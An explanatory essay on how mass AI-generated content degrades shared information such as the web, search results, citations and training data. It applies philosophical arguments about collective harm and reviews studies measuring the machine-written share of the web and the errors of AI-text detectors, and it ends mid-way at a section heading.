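# Pollution of Shared Information by Mass AI-Generated Content as a Diffuse Harm

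## What it means to pollute shared information

Information pollution occurs when false, empty or repetitive material degrades text that many people rely on. The term has a new application because people can use language models to produce plausible articles, reviews and research summaries in any quantity. Much of that text ends up on the web, in search results, in the scholarly record and in the data developers use to train later models. These stores are *shared information*, meaning that many people use them and no single user owns them. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) uses a narrower term, the digital commons, for the free and open part of these stores, including the volunteers and institutions who maintain it. *Synthetic content* is text that a language model has produced or substantially rewritten.

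Most synthetic content gives nobody grounds for complaint. Suppose a hobby blogger asks a language model for a 600-word article on removing wine stains and posts the result. A site owner who sells advertising makes the same request 5,000 times, with small changes of fabric, wine or wording, and posts everything. Each article is an *innocuous output*, meaning that a careful reader who saw only the article and the request would find no reason to refuse the request. The blogger's article might match one of the site owner's word for word, since the two cases differ only in the number of articles, which a reader can't tell from the text.

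Someone looking for advice on a stained tablecloth won't notice scrolling past one more article, such as the 3,417th of 5,000. If the 5,000 pages together make advice on stains harder to find, they are a *diffuse harm*, one that many acts produce and many people share, though no single act makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Economists would also call the lost time an *externality*, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than the person who chose to do it. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), which presents a theoretical model of a platform, its producers and its consumers, expresses the externality as the difference between what one more low-quality page costs its producer and what it costs society.

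### How text gets written, found and reused

A language model is a program that computes how likely each next word is, given the words so far, then picks one and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model with each example, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. Because several continuations are plausible, the model picks partly at random, and the same request yields a different text each time. The site owner therefore gets thousands of differently worded articles without asking for variety.

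Fluency comes out of this process more reliably than truth. *Hallucination* is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to the statistics of training. They imagine a test set, half true statements and half random plausible errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities: any statement above a certain threshold counts as valid. Some statements land in the wrong pile. The rate at which the model generates errors is then, roughly, at least twice that sorting error:

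error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells words. It has no such pattern to use for birthdays, and each person has 364 possible wrong answers. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

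That bound applies to a model after its first stage of training, before developers tune it to behave well. Tuning could teach the model to avoid the error by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

Nobody could derive the title, name and year in a bibliographic reference from a pattern, any more than they could derive a person's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different false title and a wrong year. One of the titles, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", was plausible for such a dissertation. None of the three chatbots searched the web for its answer, and a chatbot that does can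 look up the title.

Google's guide to its search engine describes three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Software then analyses each page for the index, groups it with similar pages and picks one page to represent the group. When a user types a query, the engine searches the index and ranks the matches by hundreds of factors, including the user's location and language. Google describes the engine as fully automated and guarantees no page a place in the index; low quality can keep a page out. A ranking is therefore an estimate of relevance and quality based on measurable signals, which site owners can study.

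Many people now read an assistant's answer instead of a list of links. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system fetches pages from a search index and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Google tells site owners that the model in its version may send out several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn can also trigger searches for herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. The answer is only as good as the pages retrieved. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, compare this process to the children's game of telephone. The model, rather than the user, evaluates the sources, small errors enter between page and summary, and users seldom click through to check.

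The same web supplies training data. The Common Crawl foundation publishes an archive of web pages about once a month, and the October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, reports a main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also reports trillions of tokens.

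Developers filter this material heavily. *CuraWeb* (2026), a training collection, starts from 184.9 billion documents that Common Crawl gathered between 2013 and 2024. Keeping only English text and deleting exact copies leaves 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites reduces that to 39.1 billion. The copy filter computes a fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Changing one word changes the fingerprint, so 5,000 reworded articles on wine stains would all pass, and the blacklist would stop them only if someone had already listed the site. Later stages select for quality and diversity and might well drop most of the 5,000, but a filter for bad writing would remove little prose that is competent but bland.

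### Four channels

Synthetic content can degrade shared information in at least four ways. The most visible is the *synthetic spam site*, a website that its owner fills with machine-written pages mainly to win search traffic or advertising money. The wine-stain site is an example. By 2024, Mitra and colleagues could already cite news sites that were almost entirely machine-written and funded by online advertising, as well as fake travel guides on Amazon.

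*Fabricated citations*, references to works that do not exist, damage the scholarly record. They were an early and familiar symptom of hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with references to non-existent articles as its example of false output. Unlike a wine-stain article, which may be accurate, a fabricated citation is always false. It still looks innocuous to a reader who has only the text and the request, because it has the form of a real reference. Exposing it takes a search outside the text. Once an author has published it, other authors can copy it.

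Search results can get worse even for a user who never opens a spam site, because a results page has few places near the top and a machine-written page that takes one pushes something else down. Mitra and colleagues warn that language models make it cheap to run content farms that manipulate rankings. They also describe a slower mechanism, in which search engines lose evidence about which results satisfy people. Search engines have long used clicks as that evidence, and users who read an assistant's summary click less. This loss doesn't depend on the quality of the pages, so a decline in search quality would not by itself show that synthetic pages had caused it.

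*Contamination* of training data is the presence of synthetic content in a collection that its users take to be human-written. The worry is *model collapse*, a loss of quality or diversity in models that developers train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. This definition excludes synthetic text that developers put into training on purpose. OpenAI reports using such text increasingly, for instance where real data are sparse. A developer who generates text for training knows what it is and can inspect it, but can do neither with synthetic text that arrives unlabelled in a web crawl.

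Content can pass from one of these routes to another. A page from a spam site can appear in search results, an AI assistant can use it in an answer, and a writer who trusts the assistant can repeat the content in an article. The next web crawl can then collect the same content from both the spam site and the article.

### What was there before 2022

People were filling the web with pages for search engines long before chatbots. Content farms paid freelancers small fees to write quick articles on whatever the public was searching for, such as how to remove a wine stain. Link spammers set up sites or flooded comment sections purely to link to a customer's page, because search engines treat links to a page as a sign of its worth. Machine translation then let publishers copy a page into many languages, so mass-produced machine text is not new to readers of less widely used languages. Mitra and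 colleagues cite a study by Thompson and colleagues which found that the text translated this way in those languages was disproportionately of low quality, probably because the publishers wanted advertising revenue.

Content farms used to pay someone for every article, so each article had to earn back its fee. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, the proceedings of a workshop at Columbia University, put the cost of producing content now at close to zero. ("Slop" is the popular name for low-effort synthetic content produced in bulk.) A page that earns a fraction of a cent is therefore worth posting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is one study of how far such text has spread.

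Checking the articles did not become correspondingly easier. The 5,000 articles come to three million words. An editor reading 240 words a minute would need 208 hours, more than five working weeks, and would still not know whether the advice works on silk. Automating the editor's job has proved hard. Weedon and colleagues describe research by Shaib and colleagues, who had professional editors judge news articles and answers to questions for slop and found that existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce the editors' verdicts. Noroozian and colleagues expect the burden to fall most heavily on small communities, such as the volunteers who edit an encyclopedia in a minority language, because synthetic text looks competent and finding its errors takes time they do not have.

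AI has also made long, well-organised articles easy to produce, so length and organisation no longer suggest that someone took trouble over the writing. They used to be modest evidence of care, and Mitra and colleagues point out that readers used style and thoroughness to decide what to trust.

### Where the pollution metaphor holds and where it fails

Weedon and colleagues compare slop to plastic waste, spam email and junk food. Plastic waste is the closest of these to literal pollution, since each piece is trivial and the harm comes from accumulation and the difficulty of cleaning up. Slop resembles spam in the imbalance between the sender's effort and the recipient's, and it resembles junk food in that many people like it. In all three comparisons the problem is quantity, and the pollution metaphor is sound in this respect.

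It misleads about what runs out. Mitra and colleagues cite the writer Erik Hoel, who calls AI pollution of the web a "tragedy of the commons", after the story of herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others. Reading a web page does not use it up, and a good article on wine stains remains every bit as good after 5,000 mediocre ones join it. (Bandwidth is an exception. Noroozian and colleagues relay a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that crawlers account for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. But that cost comes from machines reading, and it would arise if every page on the web were human-written.)

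Attention, time for checking and trust are all scarce. A reader with ten minutes to find out how to remove a stain doesn't get more time when there are more pages to search, and a volunteer editor who spends an evening checking a doubtful reference can't spend it writing. Readers who cannot tell careful pages from careless ones will sensibly trust both less, so careful writers lose readers through no fault of their own. The number of synthetic pages is therefore a poor measure of harm. A million pages that no search engine shows and no developer trains on do readers almost no harm, while a few hundred in the top results for a medical question could do a good deal.

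Unlike smoke, synthetic content is sometimes welcome. Noroozian and colleagues expect generative AI to help the commons as well, by translating collections and improving their catalogues. Weedon and colleagues describe political dissidents who use synthetic presenters to avoid prison, and note that the same item can be rubbish to one viewer and valued expression to another. A campaign to remove all AI-generated content would remove these uses too. Cleanup also varies in difficulty more than the comparison with plastic suggests. A search engine can drop a page from its index overnight, but nobody can easily withdraw a false reference that forty papers have copied.

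The wine-stain site raises two questions. The first is who is harmed by its 5,000 articles, since the site owner hardly is. The second is whether a rule about single outputs could have prevented them, since anyone applying it to the 3,417th article would see the same request and the same harmless text as in the blogger's case.

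## How acts with no noticeable victim can add up to a harm

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about cases like the blogger's and the site owner's, mostly with examples about food, torture and smoke. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) describes the general pattern as one in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act makes a difference. Some people infer that nobody has an outcome-based reason to hold back, which Gunnemyr calls the inefficacy argument. If the argument is sound, no one does anything wrong by posting one more machine-written article, however bad the web becomes.

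### The bandits and the torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) attacked this reasoning with a story about baked beans. A hundred bandits descend on a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they return, now wanting to avoid doing harm. Nobody can detect the pleasure of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" even though the villagers have again lost all their beans.

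The villagers have lost the same 10,000 beans as before. Glover concludes that we should count a harm too small to detect as a fraction of a detectable one, not as zero, which he calls the Principle of Divisibility. Under this principle, according to course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), each bandit is responsible for taking a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch, whichever way he collects them.

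The principle answers the excuse that an act is too small to matter. Glover distinguishes this from the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which the principle does not address. The owner of the wine-stain site could use both, saying that each page takes too little of anyone's time to notice, and that a rival would have filled the same place in the search results if he had not posted it.

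In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replaced the bandits with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns that victim's switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as before.

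The site owner is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, since he produced all 5,000 pages himself and we can simply add up what he did. Five thousand bloggers with one article each are like the Harmless Torturers. (A company whose model grants the request grants it to all of them at once, which puts the company closer to the site owner.)

Each of the Harmless Torturers may do wrong by causing a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. This explanation works only if pain can get worse by an amount too small to feel, which many people deny. Parfit answers them with a case adapted from Glover, in which a thousand people each have a pint of water for a thousand thirsty men in the desert, and a cart will share out equally whatever they pour in. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice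 once he has had a tenth of a pint. If thirst can't ease unnoticeably, each pint from the 101st to the thousandth leaves every man's thirst as bad as it was, so a whole pint would relieve a man no more than a tenth of a pint. To avoid that conclusion, we must either accept, as Parfit does, that pain can change without our noticing, or give up the assumption that "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step.

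Parfit also gives an explanation that doesn't depend on them. He claims that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because "it is one of a set of acts that together harm other ...". He thinks this explanation is less controversial, and he shows why with a case in which only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce, and the torturer presses his button. Parfit is inclined to call this wrong but knows many people who disagree. Those people can still condemn the torturers who act together, because together they harm the victims.

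The principle needs limits, or it would implicate everybody. If two men murder a third, the victim would have lived if the murderers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but this doesn't make Astaire an accomplice. Parfit therefore restricts the group to the smallest one that would have prevented the harm by acting differently. In the version he applies to the torturers, each must also know the facts and believe that enough others will act.

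Both limits matter for synthetic content. If the site owner's 5,000 pages make advice on stains hard to find, the smallest group contains only the owner, not the blogger. If instead 50,000 bloggers do the damage together, and 40,000 would have been enough, many different groups could count as the smallest, and most of the bloggers do not know they are taking part in anything.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups, which he called his own mistake in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he marked as very rough. He now held that what a person ought to do in practice depends on what that person has reason to believe, and that the measure of an act is its expected goodness, the sum of the value of each possible effect multiplied by its probability. An act with a 50 percent chance of saving twenty people and a 20 percent chance of killing five scores 10 − 1 = 9. He saw no need for a further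 claim about what *we* should do, since only individuals make decisions.

### The chance of being the act that matters

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, works out the expected-value approach in detail. His main example is a butcher who waits until he has sold, say, 25 chickens before ordering another crate of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds from a factory farm. A customer who can't tell where her purchase falls has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens' worth of suffering, so her expected contribution is one chicken's worth. If that outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken, she shouldn't buy it.

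The same calculation works for junk submissions to a magazine. Suppose the editors close to submissions at every 500th machine-written story, and each closure costs honest writers and readers 50,000 units of value. (I.e. 50,000 of whatever we measure losses in; the figures are imaginary, though a real magazine did close under such a flood.) A person about to send a story has no idea how many have arrived:

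expected loss = 1/500 × 50,000 = 100

If the hope of payment is worth 5 units to the sender, sending the story has an expected value of 5 − 100 = −95. The story will very probably do no harm, but on Kagan's view he should still not send it.

Kagan shows that it is a simplification to say only the 500th sender makes a difference. If the total number of junk stories is an exact multiple of 500, every sender makes a difference, and otherwise none does. For example, 1,340 stories cause two closures, and removing any one of them, even the 500th, leaves 1,339, which is still enough for two. If exactly 1,500 arrive, removing any one would prevent a closure. A sender who has no reason to think one remainder after dividing by 500 is likelier than another should put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 500, so the expected loss is again 100.

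Kagan allows an exception for a sender who somehow knows that exactly 1,339 others will send stories. That sender's expected loss is zero, so Kagan's theory gives no reason against sending story number 1,340.

People seldom know the exact total, but they may know enough to tell that one more act is very unlikely to make a difference. Budolfson (2018) argues this in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* with the example of Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever passed 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the 5,000 extra shirts, and so should expect to cause about one. But the chance that sales will land on exactly 18,001 is far lower than that, so a buyer should expect to cause practically no extra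 shirts. Richard's surplus acts as a buffer, and Budolfson finds buffers in the meat trade, where some stock always goes out of date or into dog food, and in the electricity grid, where one household's lights change the voltage by less than the power company can measure.

If his objection is applied to the magazine, the expected loss from one story can be much larger or smaller than the original 100 units, which is an average (the loss from a closure divided by the number of stories it takes to cause one). Suppose the editors start a fresh count each month and close if it reaches 500. When they get about 300 junk stories a month, the chance of landing on exactly 500 might be one in ten million. One story then carries an expected loss of 0.005 units, which the sender's 5 units far outweigh. In a bad month, when any total from 481 to 520 is equally likely, the chance is one in 40 and the expected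 loss is 1,250 units.

In *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, Gesang similarly objects to estimates that multiply the total harm of climate change by one person's share of emissions, because they ignore how probable any effect is.

Some buffers don't excuse the sender, though. Richard's paper shirts fall apart within a month, so no surplus carries over. But if the magazine's count never restarts, quiet months only postpone the next closure and every junk story brings it nearer, so Kagan's figure is about right.

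### Harms without a threshold

Budolfson grants, for the sake of argument, that every case has a threshold somewhere. Kagan needs this to be true, because an act with no chance of making a difference has no expected harm. He therefore tries to prove that a series of unnoticeable steps can't lead to a noticeable change. In his example, a man is attached to a torture machine with a thousand switches and asked at each setting whether he is in pain. He says no when every switch is off and yes when they are all on. If no setting ever felt different from the one before, he would still say no at the end. So at least one switch changes how he feels, perhaps so slightly that he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

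Julia Nefsky, in a reply to Kagan from the same year, denies that all cases have thresholds. "Pain" and "harm" are vague terms. The man's answer has to change at some switch, but that may only be where he happened to draw the line, and that switch need not have hurt him more than the ones before and after it. If there is no precise point at which an outcome becomes harmful, we can't calculate the chance that a particular act will cross it. "Hard to find" is vague in the same way. Nobody could name the number of mediocre pages at which good advice on wine stains stops being easy to find.

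Nefsky's later account, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), keeps the individual's reason to act but drops the requirement that the act change the outcome. Roughly, an act can help bring about an outcome if it would be part of the cause and if, at the time, there is a real possibility that the outcome will fail because there are too few such acts. A pint in the water cart helps as long as the men might still go thirsty because too few people poured, but not once the cart is full. By the same test, someone who decides against posting a filler article helps to keep search usable, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will hold back. The test establishes when a person has a reason to act, but not how much that reason weighs against the blogger's small benefit. Kagan's calculation would give that weight if we had the right probability.

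Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that individuals have such duties. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he asks whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He goes through a long list of moral principles and finds none that forbids it. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause global warming. He still thinks that governments have to act and that citizens should press them to. A single drive is a fair comparison for the blogger, but the site owner is more like someone who takes 5,000 drives and sells advertising on the car.

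### Allocating permitted amounts

Joel Feinberg reached a similar division of labour between citizens and governments, starting from the criminal law. *Harm to Others* (1984) defends a version of the harm principle, which allows the state to restrict conduct in order to prevent harm to others. The principle is hard to apply to an *accumulative harm*, which arises only when many people do something that is harmless on its own. Air pollution is the standard case. Banning every emission would stop a great deal of useful driving and manufacturing, but permitting every emission that is harmless by itself could make the air poisonous.

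Feinberg answers that a legislature has to decide how much pollution the air can take and divide that amount among the activities that pollute it, partly according to how useful they are. Until it does, there may be no fact about who has emitted too much. After that, a factory that exceeds its allowance does wrong, even if the excess alone would make nobody ill.

On this view, searching the 3,417th article for something wrong with it is pointless, because no one could tell from the text whether its publisher has used up his allowance. But clean-air law can rely on three things that the web lacks: scientists can measure how much of a pollutant is dangerous, inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney, and the chimney usually stands in a country whose legislature can regulate it.

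Andrew Kernohan developed Feinberg's idea in the 1990s and extended it from air to culture. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), the harm comes from the belief that some people matter less than others. Countless remarks and images spread this belief, each too slight to count as an injury. Kernohan argues that a liberal state may act against such a harm even though no single speaker causes it, and he favours public advocacy over punishment. His account is the closest of these to the case of synthetic content, because the harm spreads through what people say and read. However, limiting how many articles people can publish might silence some of them, a risk that limits on sulphur dioxide do not carry.

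### Why nobody complains

Law often relies on victims to come forward, but few do when a harm is diffuse. Parfit thought our moral habits have the same weakness. In a small community, it is plausible that we can't have harmed anyone if nobody has grounds for complaint, because large harms fall on neighbours who notice them. That test is unreliable when each act affects thousands or millions of strangers very slightly.

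Nathalie Smuha makes a legal version of this point about AI in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She separates harm to individuals and groups from *societal harm*, which damages an interest of society as a whole, such as fair elections, beyond the interests of its individual members. Individual complaints miss such harm because the person affected may not know that an AI system was involved, may have consented to it, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. If she sues and wins, the court compensates her for her own small loss, and the societal harm remains. Smuha takes environmental law as her model, with public monitoring and the right to bring a case without proving personal injury.

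Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) later collected similar concerns in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They screened 1,781 documents, kept 86, and found that the sources of risk scholars describe include cumulative effects and unclear responsibility. One of their examples is fake online content that lowers general trust without directly harming any one person. They report these concerns without taking a position on whether the concerns are justified.

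Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, also discuss individually acceptable outputs, but theirs mostly accumulate within one person's use of an assistant. As an illustration rather than evidence, they imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and who gets a kind, plausible reply each time that leaves the suspicion a little stronger. An investigator with that user's full history could at least look for the pattern, but there is no such shared history for five thousand bloggers who have never met.

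We can't measure a societal harm just by adding up small losses. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If one policy's victims all came from a poor minority and the other's were random, we would feel quite differently about the two, even though the totals are equal. Similarly, the expected loss of 100 units per junk story doesn't show whether the loss falls on established writers or on beginners.

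### How the four channels accumulate

Parfit and Kagan describe overfishing differently. In Parfit's example, each fisherman lowers the total catch a little. In Kagan's, a lake's fish population holds up until someone takes one fish too many, and then it crashes. Which description is right depends on the kind of fish or, for synthetic content, on the channel.

Spam sites mainly cause gradual congestion. Parfit's closest example is the commuter who drives to save himself time and delays a thousand others by two seconds each, more than half an hour in all. Suppose one filler page delays each of 20,000 searchers by half a second over a year. Together they lose 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, and 5,000 such pages would take about 13,900 hours. This sum doesn't depend on a threshold or a probability. Delays this small still matter, because commuters who each dismiss the two seconds they add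 to other people's journeys make one another late for work every day. It is harder to decide what to subtract from the total. Some searchers will find the page useful, and if it saves them more time than it takes from the rest, it does no net harm, even if it is dull. The blogger's article may well save more time than it takes, and so might some of the site owner's articles.

Search results have a threshold because a page either reaches the first screen or doesn't. Kagan's calculation applies here, with Budolfson's correction, since most filler pages never come near the top, and the engine's quality checks and its grouping of similar pages act as buffers. If one page has a 1-in-1,000 chance of displacing something better, the blogger will almost certainly displace nothing. The site owner, with 5,000 pages, can expect to displace five better ones, and if the chances are independent, the probability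 that he displaces at least one is over 99 percent. He can also improve his odds by looking up where his pages rank and posting more of whatever succeeds. His rankings work something like the light Kagan imagines at the butcher's counter, which turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. With that information available, he can't claim that he had no way of knowing which pages would matter.

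The harm of fabricated citations takes less of this theory to explain. Each one is false, its author could have checked it, and the reader who spends twenty minutes hunting for an article that doesn't exist is a noticeable victim. The harm accumulates through copying. Kagan mentions in a footnote that some acts may each have a fixed chance of triggering a bad result, regardless of what other people do, and a false reference seems to be like that. If one in a hundred false references is copied into forty later papers, and each copy wastes half an hour of somebody's time, the expected loss per reference is 0.01 × 40 × 0.5 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on top of the first reader's twenty. Budolfson's point about buffers doesn't excuse the author, because this harm doesn't depend on a combined total reaching a threshold. The calculation omits the gradual loss of confidence in references generally,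 including the real ones. No single false reference accounts for much of that loss, and Smuha's concept of societal harm describes it better than a sum of wasted minutes.

Contamination changes the distribution of training data, meaning the proportion of synthetic to human text or of common phrasings to rare ones. A 600-word article is about 800 tokens, which would be one part in roughly seven billion of a collection the size of Olmo 3's main training mix (5.9 trillion tokens). All 5,000 articles would be one part in 1.5 million. The effect of any one article depends on everything else in the collection.

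The philosophical arguments are less useful here. Kagan's proof that there must be a threshold concerns what people feel, so it doesn't apply to the make-up of a training set. His calculation would require experiments to measure how the share of synthetic text affects the quality of the resulting models. Parfit's principle, in the form he applies to the torturers, covers people who know what they are contributing to, and few bloggers think about web crawls. Nefsky's condition is easier to satisfy. If it is still open whether future collections will hold enough human writing, a person helps by labelling synthetic text or keeping it offline. Feinberg's remedy suits the problem best, since a rule can cap the proportion of synthetic text. But nobody can set the cap without knowing what proportion does damage, and that may vary between models because of developers' filters.

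## How much of the web is machine-written and what has changed with it

Recent estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Some sampled from every page a crawler could reach, including pages that predate language models, while others sampled only new pages or new articles. They also set different minimum page lengths, and only some corrected for errors in the software that detects machine-written text.

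### All pages, new pages and new articles

Visokay and colleagues have the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate *prevalence*, the share of all existing pages, old and new, that are synthetic. They count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58 percent of the captures in these archives. Prevalence was 23.6 percent in August 2026, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4 (under their statistical model, the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in this range). It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

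Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. A simple random sample would contain few of their pages, so the researchers included all of these domains and sampled from the other tiers. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages in the top tier were synthetic, compared with 27.5 percent in the least connected tier. The two lowest tiers, whose domains include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, produced 79 percent of the growth since December 2021, which is only somewhat more than their 70 percent share of pages. Someone who browses by following links will meet synthetic pages less often than the overall figure suggests, because links lead mostly to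 central sites, but a search engine can take a reader directly to less connected ones.

Prevalence also varied by language and type of site. It was 32.8 percent on English-only pages and 17.0 percent on pages with no English. On .com domains it was 29.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent on .edu and .gov.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure for English. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 percent of pages in July 2026. The share was 35 percent among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, and just 10 to 15 percent of pages had one. Dated pages aren't a random subset of the web, since news stories and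 blog posts probably carry dates more often than restaurant menus do.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also studied new material but used a different archive. They took 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and used the oldest saved copy of each page as a stand-in for its publication. They ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the longest paragraph of each English page and dropped pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 percent of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. (Some AI-assisted text, such as a human draft with corrected grammar, might not meet our definition of synthetic content.)

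The highest figure comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which studied 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, mostly AI-generated articles made up 35.9 percent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years. The share has stayed near half since early 2025. People ask chatbots to write articles more often than other kinds of pages, so this figure will be higher than one that includes contact pages and product listings.

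| Study | What it counts | Corrects for detector error? | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500+ characters, many languages, August 2026 | Yes | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | No | About 35% |
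| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | For false positives only | About half |

### What detectors get wrong

All of these studies depend on detectors. Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars, another widely used detector, measures how improbable a text is under one language model, relative to how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low score suggests machine text, because language models tend to produce text that is also probable under other language models. This method needs no labelled examples.

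A detector can wrongly flag human writing, a *false positive*, or miss machine writing. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when the web held so little synthetic content that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from those years. Its *sensitivity*, the share of machine writing it catches, was 72 percent on a standard collection of machine-written English.

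Suppose a detector with those error rates checks 1,000 pages, 50 of which are synthetic. It catches 36 of the 50 and wrongly flags 43 of the other 950, so the raw share is 7.9 percent when the true share is 5, and more than half of the flagged pages are human work. Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 are synthetic. The detector catches 288 and wrongly flags 27, which gives a raw share of 31.5 percent when the true share is 40. The raw figures overstate the small share and understate the large one, and they show growth of about 24 points when the real growth was 35. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

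true share = (raw share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the first sample, this gives (7.9 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 5 percent.

The error rates vary a great deal. Open Pangram flagged 28.5 percent of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, so it would classify more than a quarter of such pages as AI-generated even if none were. In languages other than English, it caught only 36 percent of machine text. Visokay and colleagues therefore let the false-positive rate vary with language, length, type of domain and PageRank tier, and estimated it together with prevalence.

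Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large labelled sample of real machine-written webpages. Visokay and colleagues used benchmark texts and let both error rates shift once, after 2021. Versions of their model with this shift and with a trend over time put prevalence in August 2026 between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. Without the shift, the estimate was 27.7 percent, and the model fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they instead let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl. The estimate then declined late in the series and ended between 9 and 22 percent, but the pilot data weren't enough to distinguish this model from the one with a single shift. Flags can rise because there are more synthetic pages or because the detector has become worse at recognising human ones, so the real uncertainty is much wider than 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

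Visokay and colleagues' estimate rests mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. They also ran a second, independent detector, Binoculars, on the English and bilingual pages, but they report that it was close to uninformative there.

In a Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, on the same archive and only a month earlier, but they report 10 percent, while Visokay and colleagues report 32.8 percent for English-only pages. The Pew figure is lower partly because Bestvater and colleagues required stronger signs of AI before counting a page, with a cutoff that flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. They also didn't adjust for machine text that the detector missed or exclude short pages, which detectors rarely flag. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent if they counted all English pages and skipped the step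 that extracts the main text. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but the whole range is above 10, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

### Whether growth is level or accelerating

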